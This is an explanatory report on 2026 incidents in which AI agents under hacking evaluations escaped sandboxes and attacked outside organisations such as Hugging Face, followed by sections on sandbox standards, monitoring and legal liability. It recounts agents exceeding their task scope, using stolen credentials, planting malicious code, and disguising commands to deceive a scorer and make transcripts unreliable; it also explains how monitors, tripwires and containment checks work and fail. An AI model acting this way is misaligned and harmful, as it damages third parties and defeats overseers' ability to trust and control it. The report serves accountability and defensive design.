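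Hugging Face had its own weaknesses. Its systems let a dataset run code on a production server, and the agents found powerful credentials once inside. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws familiar lessons, such as isolating whatever executes code and limiting what each credential can do. An ordinary criminal could have exploited the same weaknesses, so Hugging Face owed its users better protection. These weaknesses explain how the agents got so far, but Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

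The agents also used a service run by a customer of the cloud company Modal as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said in a statement quoted by Willison that the customer had left the service open, which let anyone on the internet run code on it. By late July, OpenAI had counted four accounts on four other services that its agents had entered during the incident with credentials they found online.

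### What METR and Redwood Research examined

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August and published their findings on the same day that OpenAI published its report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

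OpenAI had said in July that the models were looking for the test solutions. In their main correction to that account, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make flags they already had look legitimate. Some agents had other aims. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) also lists searching for solutions to particular tasks and for shared credentials.

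The agents put considerable effort into disguising their cheating. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the scorer, not people. But this method makes transcripts less reliable as evidence, and the investigators could not rule out better-hidden cases.

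The researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of the reading because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). They checked what they could and noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have detected one. They could not question the research model at all because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

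The limit on dates matters more for the question of responsibility. The agreed period formally ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the evidence came from 7 July onwards. Both Greenblatt and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, give the period as 7 to 13 July. That evidence starts on the day OpenAI approved the restart and stops before the company discovered what had happened. The investigators saw one earlier transcript, from the first agent believed to have gained administrator access. They were not asked to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

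As a result, the account of the missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. It is damaging enough to OpenAI to be credible in outline, but no outsider has publicly checked it against staff messages or interviewed the people who made the decisions. Some evidence from before the restart may survive. OpenAI told the investigators that the rebuild had erased the earlier message board, but wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old service's storage.

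OpenAI paid no fee for the review but provided about $400,000 of free use of its models. It could remove non-public information, though the researchers say they were able to disclose any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that wanting developers to keep inviting such reviews affected some of their decisions on wording and redaction. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted access like that of the US board that investigates air accidents. A wider remit would have been more useful for investigating the events of May and June than more time on the July transcripts. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios.

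### The dispute over "rogue AI"

News outlets soon described the models as having "gone rogue", a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's statement of 21 July. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that this description treats the software as a person and takes pressure off the company. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said, adding that the system had followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, stressed in the same report how little direction the models had needed. He said the operation showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in hacking by a language model.

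Cools is right about the safeguards, and OpenAI's later experiments support him. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and controlling software of its public coding product, they attacked infrastructure outside the task at less than 1% of the earlier rate. These preliminary results suggest that choices about the test setup mattered a great deal.

His claim that the models followed instructions is weaker. The models were told to use one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. OpenAI has not published the full prompt, so it is unclear what else they were told about scope. Still, Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway, often to help the other agents. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. The setup did not force the agents to take part, although more than 90% of those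 active on the board before the attack did.

OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, and one of the outside investigators calls it a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If the models' behaviour is part of the problem, a stronger sandbox won't be enough to solve it, as researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also believe.

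Both sides can be right, because people made the decisions that shaped the models' behaviour as well as those that weakened the safeguards. In the Irregular case, deciding how much to blame the setup and how much to blame the models' behaviour also meant dividing blame between the evaluator and the developer. Here OpenAI filled both roles. It disabled the classifiers and ran the training that sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. It is fair to call the agents "rogue", since they knowingly exceeded their task, but the word does little to explain how they came to do so.

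### What in-house testing changes

Testing in-house removes the risk of two companies misunderstanding each other about whether the machines are online, which may have contributed to the failure at Irregular. OpenAI also did not have to ask a partner for network logs or permission to stop a run. It could compare the models' behaviour in the test with their training, which an outside evaluator usually cannot do.

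These advantages help only if the information reaches someone who acts on it. One team at OpenAI saw the forbidden internet access in May, and on-call staff learned of the message board in June, but in July the leaders of incident response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. A contract with an outside evaluator might have required written notice of the first breach, and OpenAI could have imposed the same rule on its own teams.

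In-house testing also leaves the developer dependent on other companies' software, and it removes a possible outside check. At Irregular, a customer eventually found the problem and the evaluator warned its other customers. OpenAI wanted the test results, and it also judged whether the June alarm was serious enough to interrupt the test and whether it was safe to restart in July. There is no public evidence that wanting the results influenced either decision, but nobody outside the company could question those decisions before the agents reached Hugging Face.

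## Technical standards for sandboxes and testing arrangements

In July 2026, OpenAI judged for itself that its repaired sandbox was safe enough to use again. Guidance on such decisions existed, but most of it was voluntary and dealt mainly with protecting the evaluator's own machines or getting accurate scores. Since August, governments, developers and evaluators have written rules that do more to protect organisations not involved in the tests, though few are binding.

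### Guidance before July 2026

AISI released its sandboxing toolkit on 7 August 2025, along with a protocol for deciding how strictly to isolate a test. AISI classifies isolation along three separate axes:

- tooling, meaning which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code;
- host, meaning how well the sandbox keeps the model from taking over the computer underneath;
- network, meaning which other systems the model can reach, including those on the internet.

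Isolation in AISI's own test in July 2026 varied widely by axis. Tooling isolation was weak because the agents could run commands and download more tools. Host isolation was strong because each agent worked in a virtual machine. Network isolation was almost absent because AISI had allowed internet access.

The toolkit contains three plugins for Inspect, AISI's testing software. One sets up small groups of containers, one runs larger environments that grow and shrink with demand, and one provides virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI expected a senior manager and a technical lead to choose among them case by case. Deciding case by case suits tests that differ widely, but it works only if the two revisit their choices as models improve, which AISI admits it was slow to do.

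The axes also describe how a sandbox should work and can't show whether it does. Irregular's environment would have looked well isolated on paper. Even basic separation requires some care from the evaluator. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, in the Inspect documentation, a model's tool calls run inside the main testing program, and the work they start often needs to happen in an isolated environment. A carelessly written tool could therefore run a model's code alongside the software meant to control it.

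CAISI, METR and Apollo Research have all adopted AISI's sandboxes. AISI reports that Apollo gave up its own testing framework after a three-month trial, partly because of these sandboxes. Shared software saves each evaluator from repeating the same mistakes, but a flaw in it could affect several evaluators at once.

Other guidance from this period mostly addressed measurement quality. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for third-party evaluators in July, the same month as the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. The guidance excludes tests of agents, including the hacking tests that went wrong. It lists sandbox configuration among the "methodological considerations" of such tests and refers readers to other sources, including AI 800-2, a draft from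 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force, since developers who sign it use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3 of its safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show internal and external validity. External validity means that test results also hold in the real world. The code also covers the access that developers give outside evaluators, but it places the duties on the developers.

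In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, which discusses how to model threats, where to set danger thresholds and how to prevent misuse. These topics concern what an attacker could do with a model. The July incidents involved no attacker and happened when a model was trying to finish a test.

### The US practices of October 2026

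The US agencies NIST, NSA (intelligence) and CISA (civilian cyber defence) addressed that problem directly on 16 October in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are meant for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so they apply to Irregular as much as to OpenAI. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests.

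The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise explicit or implicit limits set by its operator. Implicit limits matter in the 2026 cases because none of Anthropic's prompts at Irregular said which systems were in scope. Under the US definition, an evaluator that forgot to write down the scope can't argue that the model had no limits to break.

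Another category, near-misses, covers events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The failed attack on OpenAI's package mirror on 8 May would probably have qualified. Recording it as a near-miss would have given OpenAI a reason to examine the mirror seven weeks before agents took control of it.

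The definition excludes actions an agent takes after an outsider hijacks it with hidden instructions, because the agencies count those actions as instructed. That makes sense when a criminal writes the instructions. It is less clear how the definition applies when another agent writes them, as in AISI's test, where later agents followed directions that an earlier one had left in public.

NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists the main controls. Operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, discard machines after a single use where possible, and send permitted network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also decide in advance when to shut an agent down, including when a monitor fails or is tampered with. Tampering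 is a realistic concern because OpenAI's agents read the credentials for one of the company's monitoring tools.

Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk. If OpenAI had followed this practice on 7 July, a senior person would have had to accept the risk of the restart. The practice might not have revealed the second unknown flaw in the mirror, but OpenAI would have found it harder to treat the incident as a single bug that had been fixed.

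In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, criticises the practices because the agencies wrote them for organisations that train, test or deploy agents, and none of the organisations harmed in 2026 was training or testing one at the time. The criticism is partly fair. One of the ten practices concerns coordination with affected parties, but a company such as Hugging Face would find little in the document about preparing for an attack. Still, it would be odd to make bystanders responsible for defending themselves against tests they never agreed to, when an evaluator can protect all of them at once by closing its network.

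His technical objection is stronger. The agencies recommend monitoring the model, the software that runs it, the host computer and the network, but their list omits accounts and access tokens. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face with other people's credentials, and AISI's agents registered accounts of their own. A service that accepts a token keeps its own record of the token's use, which an agent in a sandbox would have difficulty altering.

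### What the companies have promised

Anthropic went furthest in setting rules for outside evaluators. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows in-house, and resumed external hacking tests with those practices in place. In September, it described them as requirements for partners. An evaluator that refuses them loses access to the models, so they are effectively binding. Anthropic did not explain how it would check partners' compliance.

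OpenAI's plan of 26 August mostly concerns its own research systems. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code, with one layer of network controls around each sandbox and an independent layer around the whole computing cluster. It also bars high-risk work from "transitive" internet access, which is a connection through another service. OpenAI's agents got out in July through such a connection. The plan sets no equivalent terms for outside evaluators, although OpenAI promised on 4 August to review its arrangements with them.

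Irregular promised to agree on each exercise's setup with its customers and document it, read more transcripts by hand, recheck fictional names before each run, and create an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. These changes are sensible, but they have no published deadlines. Irregular's white paper on safe testing, which could have made them a standard for others, still had no publication date in early November.

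In September, OpenAI also proposed safety cases for training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. As *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains, safety-critical industries have long used them. For a sandbox, the developer would have to write down why it believes the containment will hold and what evidence would show that it won't. This would have been useful in May and June, when OpenAI's staff had evidence that the isolation would not hold but kept using it. Safety cases would help less with flaws nobody knows about, and their value depends on whether anyone can reject a weak one.

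| Document | Whom it binds | Does it cover outside evaluators? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's toolkit and protocol (August 2025) | Nobody | Yes, anyone can use them |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Developers that sign it | Indirectly, through the access developers give |
| Frontier Model Forum report (February 2026) | Nobody | It addresses developers |
| International Network guidance (July 2026) | Nobody | Yes, but it excludes tests of agents |
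| Irregular's promises (August 2026) | Irregular, by its own promise | Only Irregular |
| OpenAI's plan (August 2026) | OpenAI, by its own promise | No |
| Anthropic's practices (August 2026) | Partners testing its pre-release models with reduced safeguards | Yes |
| US practices (October 2026) | Nobody | Yes |

### The main requirements and the reasons for them

Blocking outbound traffic by default limits the damage when someone forgets to configure the isolation controls. If Irregular's machines had been set up this way, that mistake would have caused a failed download instead of a break-in. Anthropic allows one outside connection, to the model, and wants the keys for that connection kept outside the sandbox so that the model under test can't take them.

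An evaluator also needs proof that the block works. Anthropic requires its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. In August, it reviewed its recent in-house tests and found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, although none had led to a break-in to an outside system.

Trying to load a public website would have exposed Irregular's open path, but not the flaws in OpenAI's package mirror. Anthropic asks partners to look for flaws of that kind by letting the model attack the sandbox before the real test. The model first studies the configuration, then tries to escape, and is told to stop and report if it succeeds. A human supervises closely, there is no internet connection, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. A short rehearsal without an escape is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, because the real test may involve thousands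 of runs. The rehearsal also relies partly on the model to report an escape, which is one reason a human supervises it.

Checking fictional names against real domains is a backup to sealing the network, since a shared name does no harm in a sealed one. Irregular now intends to repeat the check before each run because people keep registering new domains. An evaluator could avoid much of this work by registering the fictional domains it uses. It could also use an ending such as ".test", which is reserved for testing, though a model might then infer that the target isn't real.

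The scope should be in writing because, as AISI learned, models do not reliably infer it. Anthropic wants every prompt to list the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has misconfigured the network, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real websites as simulated. A closed network is still necessary because the influence of a written scope can fade during a long run.

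Evaluators should also confirm that tasks have a solution. In all four sets of incidents, some models went out of scope after their task became impossible or appeared to be. Anthropic asks partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding checks that the intended route works. Evaluators have to keep checking during the run, because a task also becomes impossible if its target shuts down.

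Finally, someone needs the authority to stop a run. Under OpenAI's new procedure, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to respond when monitors report that a model may have crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't establish in that time that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, before this procedure was in place, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the alarm. An outside evaluator could tell its customer, before the test begins, which person has the authority to stop a run.

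### Why reading a sample of transcripts is not enough

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A small random sample is likely to miss bad runs when they are rare. Anthropic initially found six affected runs among 141,006. A reviewer who read a random 1% of those runs would have about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of finding at least one of the six.

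| Share read | Transcripts | Chance of finding at least one of six bad runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,400 | 1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6% |
| 10% | about 14,100 | 1 − 0.90⁶ ≈ 47% |
| 39% | about 55,000 | 1 − 0.61⁶ ≈ 95% |

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every bad run they read. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one by reading 10% of the runs falls from 47% to about 26%. A reviewer who finds one bad run also learns little about the others. Four of the six came from a single incident, so a 10% sample would include at least one run from each of the three incidents only about once in 300 attempts.

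A targeted search works much better. In its later, wider search, Anthropic looked first for signs of internet access, which left only about 2% of the transcripts to review. Network logs would narrow the search further, because a test machine that is supposed to be sealed has no reason to contact a public address. But searching old transcripts can find a break-in only after it has happened.

### Why live monitoring is hard

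An authorised attack on a practice server can use the same commands as an intrusion into a real company's server, so ordinary security alarms go off throughout a hacking test.

This problem is worse when incidents are rare. Across Anthropic's 141,006 runs, a monitor that caught every bad run and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones would produce six real alarms and about 1,400 false ones, or about 235 false alarms for each real one. Staff who have dismissed 200 false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one.

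Anthropic addresses this by requiring partners to give the monitor the scope of the exercise, so that it can check where an attack is going as well as what it looks like. In a sealed test, this can be as simple as an alarm on any connection to a public address. If the test allows internet access, the monitor must identify the purpose of each connection, since downloading a tool may be acceptable but registering an account under a false name is not. Anthropic therefore treats internet access as an exception, and for each such test works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop out-of-scope runs.

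Tripwires avoid some of the difficulty. An operator plants something that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch, such as a fake credential, and treats any contact with it as an alarm. OpenAI and the US agencies favour this method. In a hacking test, the tripwire must be outside the test's scope, because stealing credentials within that scope may be part of the task.

Monitors also need to act quickly. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity, and its staff then have another 30 minutes to decide how to respond. Mythos 5's malicious package was online for less than an hour, so this procedure might have been too slow to prevent the damage. Anthropic's new in-house monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a human. Blocking first is clearly better for an action like publishing malware, even though some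 false alarms will interrupt legitimate tests.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company appears to have verified this, and an alarm alone would not have been enough, since one had already worked in June. The monitoring is also expensive, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, by OpenAI's estimate. A developer can absorb this expense more easily than a small evaluator, so a developer that demands such monitoring from its partners should expect to help pay for it.

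### Whether tighter isolation spoils the measurement

Evaluators who want open internet access can cite the standards in support. The EU code requires external validity, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to reproduce the conditions of real use "as far as is practical". A sealed test does not fully reproduce those conditions, because real attackers have internet access.

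This objection applies to fewer tests than it might seem. Most of Anthropic's hacking evaluations run without an internet connection, and developers have relied on such tests for years. Long campaigns that involve outside services and people are harder to test this way, because a simulation may leave out an opportunity that a real attacker would have found. The resulting score should carry a warning that it may be too low, and the developer should account for this uncertainty when choosing safeguards for release.

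Open internet access can also make a measurement less accurate. Kimi K3 found an answer online, which did not show that it could hack the target. Opus 4.7 spent part of its exercise attacking an unrelated company, so those runs provided little evidence of its ability to attack the intended target. Isolation makes some results more accurate, so the choice involves more than trading realism for safety.

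If requiring solvable tasks limits evaluators to those someone has already solved, they can't measure abilities beyond those of the people who designed the test. AISI's newest range deliberately has no planted way in. Requiring only that tasks be "solvable in principle" allows some such tests, but an evaluator can't always establish even that. When it can't, it should at least give the model a way to report that the task is impossible. This doesn't make the task easier, and it removed the harmful behaviour in one of Anthropic's replays.

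Stopping runs also affects scores. If a monitor ends a run early and the evaluator counts it as a failure, the model looks less capable than it is. Excluding the run has a similar effect if the most capable runs are also the most likely to go out of scope. The evaluator should report these runs separately and state how far the model got and why each run ended.

### A model division of duties

The table below combines Anthropic's practices, OpenAI's plan, AISI's lessons, Irregular's promises and the US practices. None of them covers the full division of duties. Where none assigns a duty, the table assigns it to whoever controls that part of the test.

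| Duty | Developer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Considers it together with any request for reduced safeguards | Justifies it for each test |
| Isolation | Sets a minimum standard | Blocks outbound traffic by default and keeps model keys outside the sandbox |
| Proof of isolation | Sees the result before enabling the model | Checks every route out before each evaluation and supervises the escape rehearsal |
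| Fictional names | Reports any match it notices | Checks them against real companies and domains before each run |
| Prompt and scope | Checks that its wording matches the environment | Lists targets, permitted actions and boundaries |
| Solvable tasks | Supplies a working way for the model to quit | Confirms a solution exists and keeps the target running |
| Live monitoring | Watches the model's reasoning and actions where it has access | Watches network traffic and compares all activity with the scope |
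| Stopping a run | Names a person who can withdraw the model | Names a person who can shut down the machines |
| Restarting | Has a senior leader approve the remaining risk | Tests containment again and shows what changed |
| Records | Keeps the transcripts it receives | Keeps the version, configuration, approvals and changes for every run |

The last duty, which SC Media's columnist proposed, would probably have settled much of the argument over what Irregular had promised its customers.

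Some duties appear in both columns because either party may see a problem that the other misses. Each should be able to stop a run without the other's consent. This carries a risk for independent testing, since a developer could withdraw its model when the results look embarrassing. Requiring a written reason for every stop, which the evaluator can publish, would make that harder to hide. In an in-house test, the evaluator's duties should go to a team that does not depend on the results, or the same people will again be deciding whether their own test is safe to continue.

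## Who is legally liable: computer-crime law, negligence and contracts

A bystander organisation has no contract with the developer or the evaluator, so any claim has to rest on the general law. In the Irregular cases, it could sue the evaluator, the developer or both. OpenAI was both developer and evaluator in the Hugging Face case, and a claim over AISI's test would be against the British government.

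The organisation will usually want to recover what it spent investigating and repairing the damage. Computer-crime law covers these costs but generally requires intent. Carelessness is enough for a negligence claim, but negligence law often excludes such costs.

### The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. Under its broadest offence, a prosecutor must prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer, had no authorisation or exceeded it, and obtained information from a "protected computer". The last term covers almost any machine connected to the internet. Three further offences deal with damage:

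- knowingly sending a program or command and intentionally causing damage with it;
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage;
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss, even by accident.

Victims can also sue for compensation and a court order. They must normally show losses of at least $5,000 within one year, which can include the cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems. Hugging Face would probably meet that threshold easily, since it rebuilt compromised machines, replaced credentials and hired forensic specialists, according to Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*. The GitHub maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious code probably would not, because a few hours of unpaid work are unlikely to reach $5,000. The CFAA also rules out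 civil claims for negligently designed software, so it would not support one against JFrog, the maker of OpenAI's package mirror.

The table applies these elements to one example of each type of containment failure.

| Element | Open path (Opus 4.7 at Irregular) | Sandbox escape (OpenAI's agents) | Out-of-scope action (Mythos 5 at AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a protected computer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
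| No authorisation | Yes | Yes | Doubtful where a site lets anyone open an account |
| Information or damage | Copied data and deleted an account | Copied code and compromised servers | Limited, since the maintainer refused the code |
| Intent of a person | No evidence of it | No direct evidence, but earlier warnings | Staff intended internet access, not the attack |
| Loss of $5,000 | Likely | Very likely | Unlikely for the maintainer |

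It can be hard to show that an out-of-scope action was unauthorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer searched a database he was allowed to use, intending to sell the information. The Supreme Court decided that he had not exceeded his authorisation, because that requires entering a part of a computer that is closed to the user. Anyone can open a GitHub account and propose a change to a public project. Doing so under a false name to plant malicious code may be fraud, but it is not clearly unauthorised access.

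Intent is the main obstacle in all three cases. Irregular and Anthropic meant Opus 4.7 to attack a fictional company's machines and believed it could reach nothing else. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a company could be liable for recklessness if it switches off safeguards and leaves a capable hacking model with a route to the internet. But recklessness is enough only for causing the damage. The access must still be intentional, and a company that carelessly lets a model reach a stranger's server has not obviously intended to access that server.

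A court could try to use the model's own intent instead. Above the Law cites a paper by the legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that the law should judge intent by how something functions, regardless of whether it has a mind. By that test, Opus 4.7 intended to enter a real company's system, since it wrote in all four runs that the system was real. But a prosecutor would still have to attribute that intent to Anthropic or Irregular. A company commits a federal crime through the people who work for it, and US agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it.

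A prosecutor might also rely on wilful blindness, the doctrine that people who deliberately avoid learning a fact can be treated as knowing it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that the doctrine could matter when a company deploys a capable agent and avoids asking how the agent does its work. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that carelessness is not enough and that the defendant must have believed the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

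OpenAI's staff had seen forbidden internet access in May and agents moving through the company's network in June. But they investigated both the June alarm and the July outage, and nothing published suggests that anyone avoided finding out about attacks on outsiders. Different people also knew different things. Some courts have let juries combine what a company's employees knew, but that helps more to prove knowledge than intent.

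The legal position would change if someone at a developer or evaluator saw a model attacking a real company and let it continue. From then on, the developer or evaluator could hardly say that the access was an accident.

Cohen and colleagues point to Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, which directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA enforcement against people who use AI for illegal access. The order did not change the elements of any offence.

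### The Morris worm

In August, Bruce Schneier asked on his blog, Schneier on Security, why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). He wrote of the Morris worm, "That was also an experiment that escaped the lab." In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program to show that computer networks were poorly secured. He did not want it to slow anyone's machine. The program checked whether each computer already had a copy. If it found one, it installed another only one time in seven, in case an administrator had faked the result. Morris had badly underestimated how often the program would check each computer, and the copies overwhelmed machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Dealing with the worm cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each site.

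Morris argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the court held that the government only had to prove he intended the unauthorised access. His sentence remained three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The case helps a prosecutor because Morris was liable even though his program carried out the break-ins without further direction and its effects surprised him. OpenAI could not rely on either fact alone as a defense.

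But the comparison fails on the point that decided the case, because Morris wrote and released his worm onto a network to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI built a sandbox to keep its agents out of them. A commenter on Schneier's post made much the same objection, writing that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness.

In other precedents, too, the company was not trying to keep its software away from the victim's computer. Cohen and colleagues cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), where a court allowed a CFAA claim over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged cars, but Porsche had meant to send the update to those cars. Alston & Bird discusses Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped in customers' accounts after Amazon had told the company to stop. A court treated the AI agent's conduct as an ordinary question of computer access and granted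 a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. But Perplexity had designed its browser to use sites like Amazon's.

### Negligence

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a loss for which the law allows compensation.

**Duty** should be the easiest of these to establish. People who create a risk generally have to take reasonable care not to injure those it foreseeably threatens. By July 2026, a developer could foresee that a hacking model might leave its assigned task. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, seldo points to the paper on ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running. OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper, which came out on 11 May. In its tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because the model obtained the other 90 through flaws it had not been assigned. This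 shows that the agents would depart from the intended route when another was available, though not that they would attack outsiders.

**Breach** depends on what a reasonable evaluator would have done. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss (*B* < *P* × *L*).

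Suppose Irregular runs 5,000 simulations before a release, one in 10,000 leads to a break-in (the top of its reported range), and a break-in costs $1 million. The expected loss is 5,000 × 1/10,000 × $1 million, or $500,000. Testing the outgoing connection takes an engineer perhaps an hour. Irregular learned its incident rate only afterwards, but even a rate a thousand times lower would have meant an expected loss of $500, which would probably have justified the check.

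The comparison is closer for AISI, because restricting the connection would have made its test less realistic. AISI's statement that open internet access was common practice is relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats had gone to sea without radios and missed a storm warning. Few operators carried radios for this purpose at the time, but the court still found the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

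In OpenAI's case, the strongest evidence of breach is the decision to let the test continue on 27 June and the restart on 7 July. Failing to find an unknown flaw in another company's software is easier to excuse than relying on that software again after agents had taken control of it.

**Causation** is straightforward if a closed connection would have prevented the break-in. A defendant might reply that the model's independent decision broke the chain between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. That argument is weak if the test instructed the model to hack. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, also bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the victim was partly at fault.

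Irregular's account suggests that several developers' models attacked the same company, which would make causation harder to prove. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not tell whose shot had hit him. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he was not responsible. A company in a similar position could cite that case against the developers, but suing Irregular, which ran all the tests, would be simpler.

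**Loss** is the most serious difficulty. Courts in the United States and England generally refuse compensation in negligence for purely economic loss, which means lost money without injury to a person or damage to property. In the English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1972), a contractor cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that batch, but not the profit on batches it could not make while the power was off. California's Supreme Court applied the rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers after a gas leak drove residents from the area. Courts fear that without this limit, a single mistake could lead to claims from an almost unlimited number of people.

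Most losses in the 2026 incidents look economic. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted by Schneier on Security, the only customer content that OpenAI's agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test. So Hugging Face's main cost was probably responding to the incident. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked may have a stronger claim because the model deleted a user account, but courts disagree about whether losing data counts as property damage. The companies whose systems Gemini entered would have more difficulty making a claim because Gemini reportedly took nothing.

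Exceptions include cases where the parties have a special relationship. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but that relationship is unlikely to qualify because it had nothing to do with the test.

### When a developer answers for its evaluator

If a court finds that Irregular was negligent, the victim may still want to sue Anthropic, which has far more money. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, but a client is generally not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, because the client does not control how the contractor works and the contractor is usually better placed to prevent accidents and insure against them.

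US courts make an exception for inherently dangerous work, meaning work likely to harm others unless someone takes special precautions. Without this exception, a company could avoid responsibility for a dangerous activity by hiring a small firm with few assets. The usual example is blasting. If flying rock damages a neighbour's house, the neighbour can sue the client. But if the contractor's truck hits a car on the way to the site, only the contractor is liable, because driving is not what makes blasting dangerous.

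An evaluator's failure to close an internet connection is more like the flying rock. Containment is the special precaution that this work requires, as Anthropic itself accepts. Most computing projects do not involve telling a model to break into systems, which weakens the argument a developer could make that a configuration mistake is ordinary carelessness.

The wording of the exception gives the developer a better argument. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, describes this liability in terms of physical harm, so a court would have to extend it to cover copied data and investigation costs. English courts would be even more reluctant to do so. In *Biffa Waste v. Maschinenfabrik* (2008), the Court of Appeal said the exception for dangerous work should be kept as narrow as possible.

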